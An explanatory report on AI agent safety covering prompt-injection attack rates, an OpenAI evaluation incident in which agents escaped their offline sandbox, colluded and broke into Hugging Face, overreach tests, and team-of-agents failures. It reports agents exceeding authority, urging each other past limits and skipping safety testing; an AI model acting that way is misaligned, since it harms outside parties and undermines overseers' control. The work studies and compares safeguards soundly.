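Results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. The security company Gray Swan replays 1,804 attacks from public competitions against agents that write code, use tools and control a screen. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against the best model from another developer. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% in July, before the benchmark gained hundreds of newer attacks. Anthropic had also changed the test conditions, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

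In a separate test of coding agents, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic's safeguard was a set of probes that look for planted instructions in whatever the tools return:

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
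|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the fixed attacks but worse here, and the smaller Sonnet 5 did best of all, so a more capable model is not always safer. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely know the exact set-up or get 200 attempts without anyone noticing. But Anthropic's browser tests replay attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so they may underestimate the risk from attackers who tailor their attacks to a newer model.

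### Agents that exceed their authority

Even without outside influence, an agent can also do more than its user asked. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to find the cause of a stray scrollbar. He returned to his computer to find the agent opening windows in his browsers, though he hadn't told it to use a browser. No harm resulted.

The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, which were supposed to work offline and without contact with each other, gained internet access, exchanged messages and broke into other systems, including parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An internal research model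 did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents obtained credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They had also accessed accounts or systems belonging to users of other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

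Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm outside systems, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. An agent that recognises a limit may therefore still cross it, especially when other agents urge it on.

People also missed warnings. One OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models four days after Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests.

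### What the later tests found

OpenAI then tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Customers would probably see a much lower rate from Sol, because OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions can reduce this behaviour more than a hundredfold.

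The drop to zero is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that Astra never oversteps. Even 300 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of 1%. The test also closely resembles the incident, and OpenAI has been training newer models against the behaviours behind it. OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different. It also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which could weaken the safeguard that would have caught the first incident.

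A second OpenAI test covers more ordinary computer use. The tasks are ones that OpenAI chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are much higher than a typical user should expect. Lower is better:

| Model | Harmful or unintended outcomes | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | |
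| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Automatic review uses a separate model to examine an agent's actions and block dangerous ones. It cut Sol's rate of harmful actions by about 80% but Astra's by only 25%. Astra, the newer and better model, did less harm without review than Sol did with it. Perhaps the harmful actions that Astra still takes are harder for a reviewer to recognise.

OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its competitors' models in a simple shared harness, without the protections that each company adds to its products. The comparison with Claude is therefore less certain than the improvement from Sol to Astra. OpenAI also left out the rule that makes its agents ask for confirmation, so the results don't show how much that rule helps.

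### Why teams of agents check less

A team of agents may behave badly even when each agent behaves well alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

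The task set two goals that no program could meet together. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, so the lowest possible average is

$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445.$$

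The agents had to decide which goal mattered more. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's gap on one task therefore doesn't predict its gap on another.

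Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave things for someone else to handle. Each programmer worked on its own part, so the team was less likely to test the complete program on real data, find that it missed patients and fix it. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points.

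This is good evidence for their explanation, but not proof. The language model that classified the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its classifications. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic, and the conflict between goals was deliberately severe.

Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any file. On the recommender task, this brought most models close to the single agent's score, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points below it.

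Keeping an agent strictly within its assignment prevents overreach, such as breaking into another company, but the agent may then also ignore a fatal flaw in a colleague's code. Giving one agent wider authority solves the second problem but makes that agent's own mistakes more dangerous.

### What the safeguards cost

A confirmation step makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it does something consequential. Such a step would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but only if the hosting company's system had required it, because an agent that mistakes live data for a test copy has no reason to request approval.

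If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that asked for confirmation only before those calls would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 calls. If it asked before every call, the user would probably soon start approving requests without reading them. Confirmation also makes an agent much less useful for unattended work, since a run that needs approval overnight may have to wait until morning. OpenAI says that Astra can continue with other parts of a coding task while it waits for an answer.

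Narrow permissions cause fewer interruptions and work whatever the cause of the bad action. An agent that can read emails but not send them can't forward them to an attacker. Credentials limited to the staging environment would have kept the PocketOS agent away from the live database. However, setting the limits takes effort, and they sometimes prevent the agent from finishing a task. The Hugging Face incident also shows that very capable agents can find ways around technical limits, so permissions protect better against mistakes than against an agent that persistently tries to exceed them.

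Making actions reversible doesn't interrupt anyone, and for data it means keeping backups where the agent can't delete them. Princeton University researchers consider such mechanisms especially important when no person checks an action before it takes effect. These mechanisms do little to undo a leaked message or a completed purchase. Backups can fall short even for data, as the partial recovery in the July database case shows.

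Automatic review has the best numerical support, including the drop from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol. Anthropic now combines its probes with a second check that blocks potentially dangerous actions, and uses this combination by default in its coding product. Automatic review can run all night without a person, but it also stops harmless work, which OpenAI acknowledges without giving a rate. If one task in 1,000 would do serious harm, and the reviewer catches every harmful task but wrongly stops 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven stops will be false alarms.

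The evidence for the other three safeguards comes mostly from accidents in which they were missing. These accidents suggest that the safeguards matter but don't show how much harm they prevent. The safeguards work best together. For example, a company might let an agent edit a copy freely, have software review its changes, and require a person's approval only when the changes go live.

### Fewer failures per task, but more tasks

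Strong evidence supports the view that better models will solve the problem. The rate of harmful outcomes on OpenAI's computer-use test fell by almost 90% from Sol to Astra, which were released two months apart. Harmful side effects on WorkBench fell by more than 90% over two years. An agent that seldom takes dangerous actions also needs fewer confirmations and blocks.

The opposing argument is that wide use makes even very rare failures certain. *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* (Montti, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind scientist's view that any system will naturally fail at scale. If an agent does serious harm in one task in a million, it will do so ten times in 10 million tasks, on average. If a new model is ten times safer but people use it for twenty times as many tasks, the total number of failures doubles.

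Failures may also be correlated, which is hard to see from an average failure rate. If a planted instruction works on one copy of a model, it will probably work on many others, so a single email could compromise thousands of inboxes on the same day.

Both arguments can be right. A person deciding whether an agent should book an eye test needs to know the risk per task, and that risk is falling. A company with millions of users has to prepare for the failures that will still occur, including some that weaker models couldn't have caused. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so only because they were very good at hacking.
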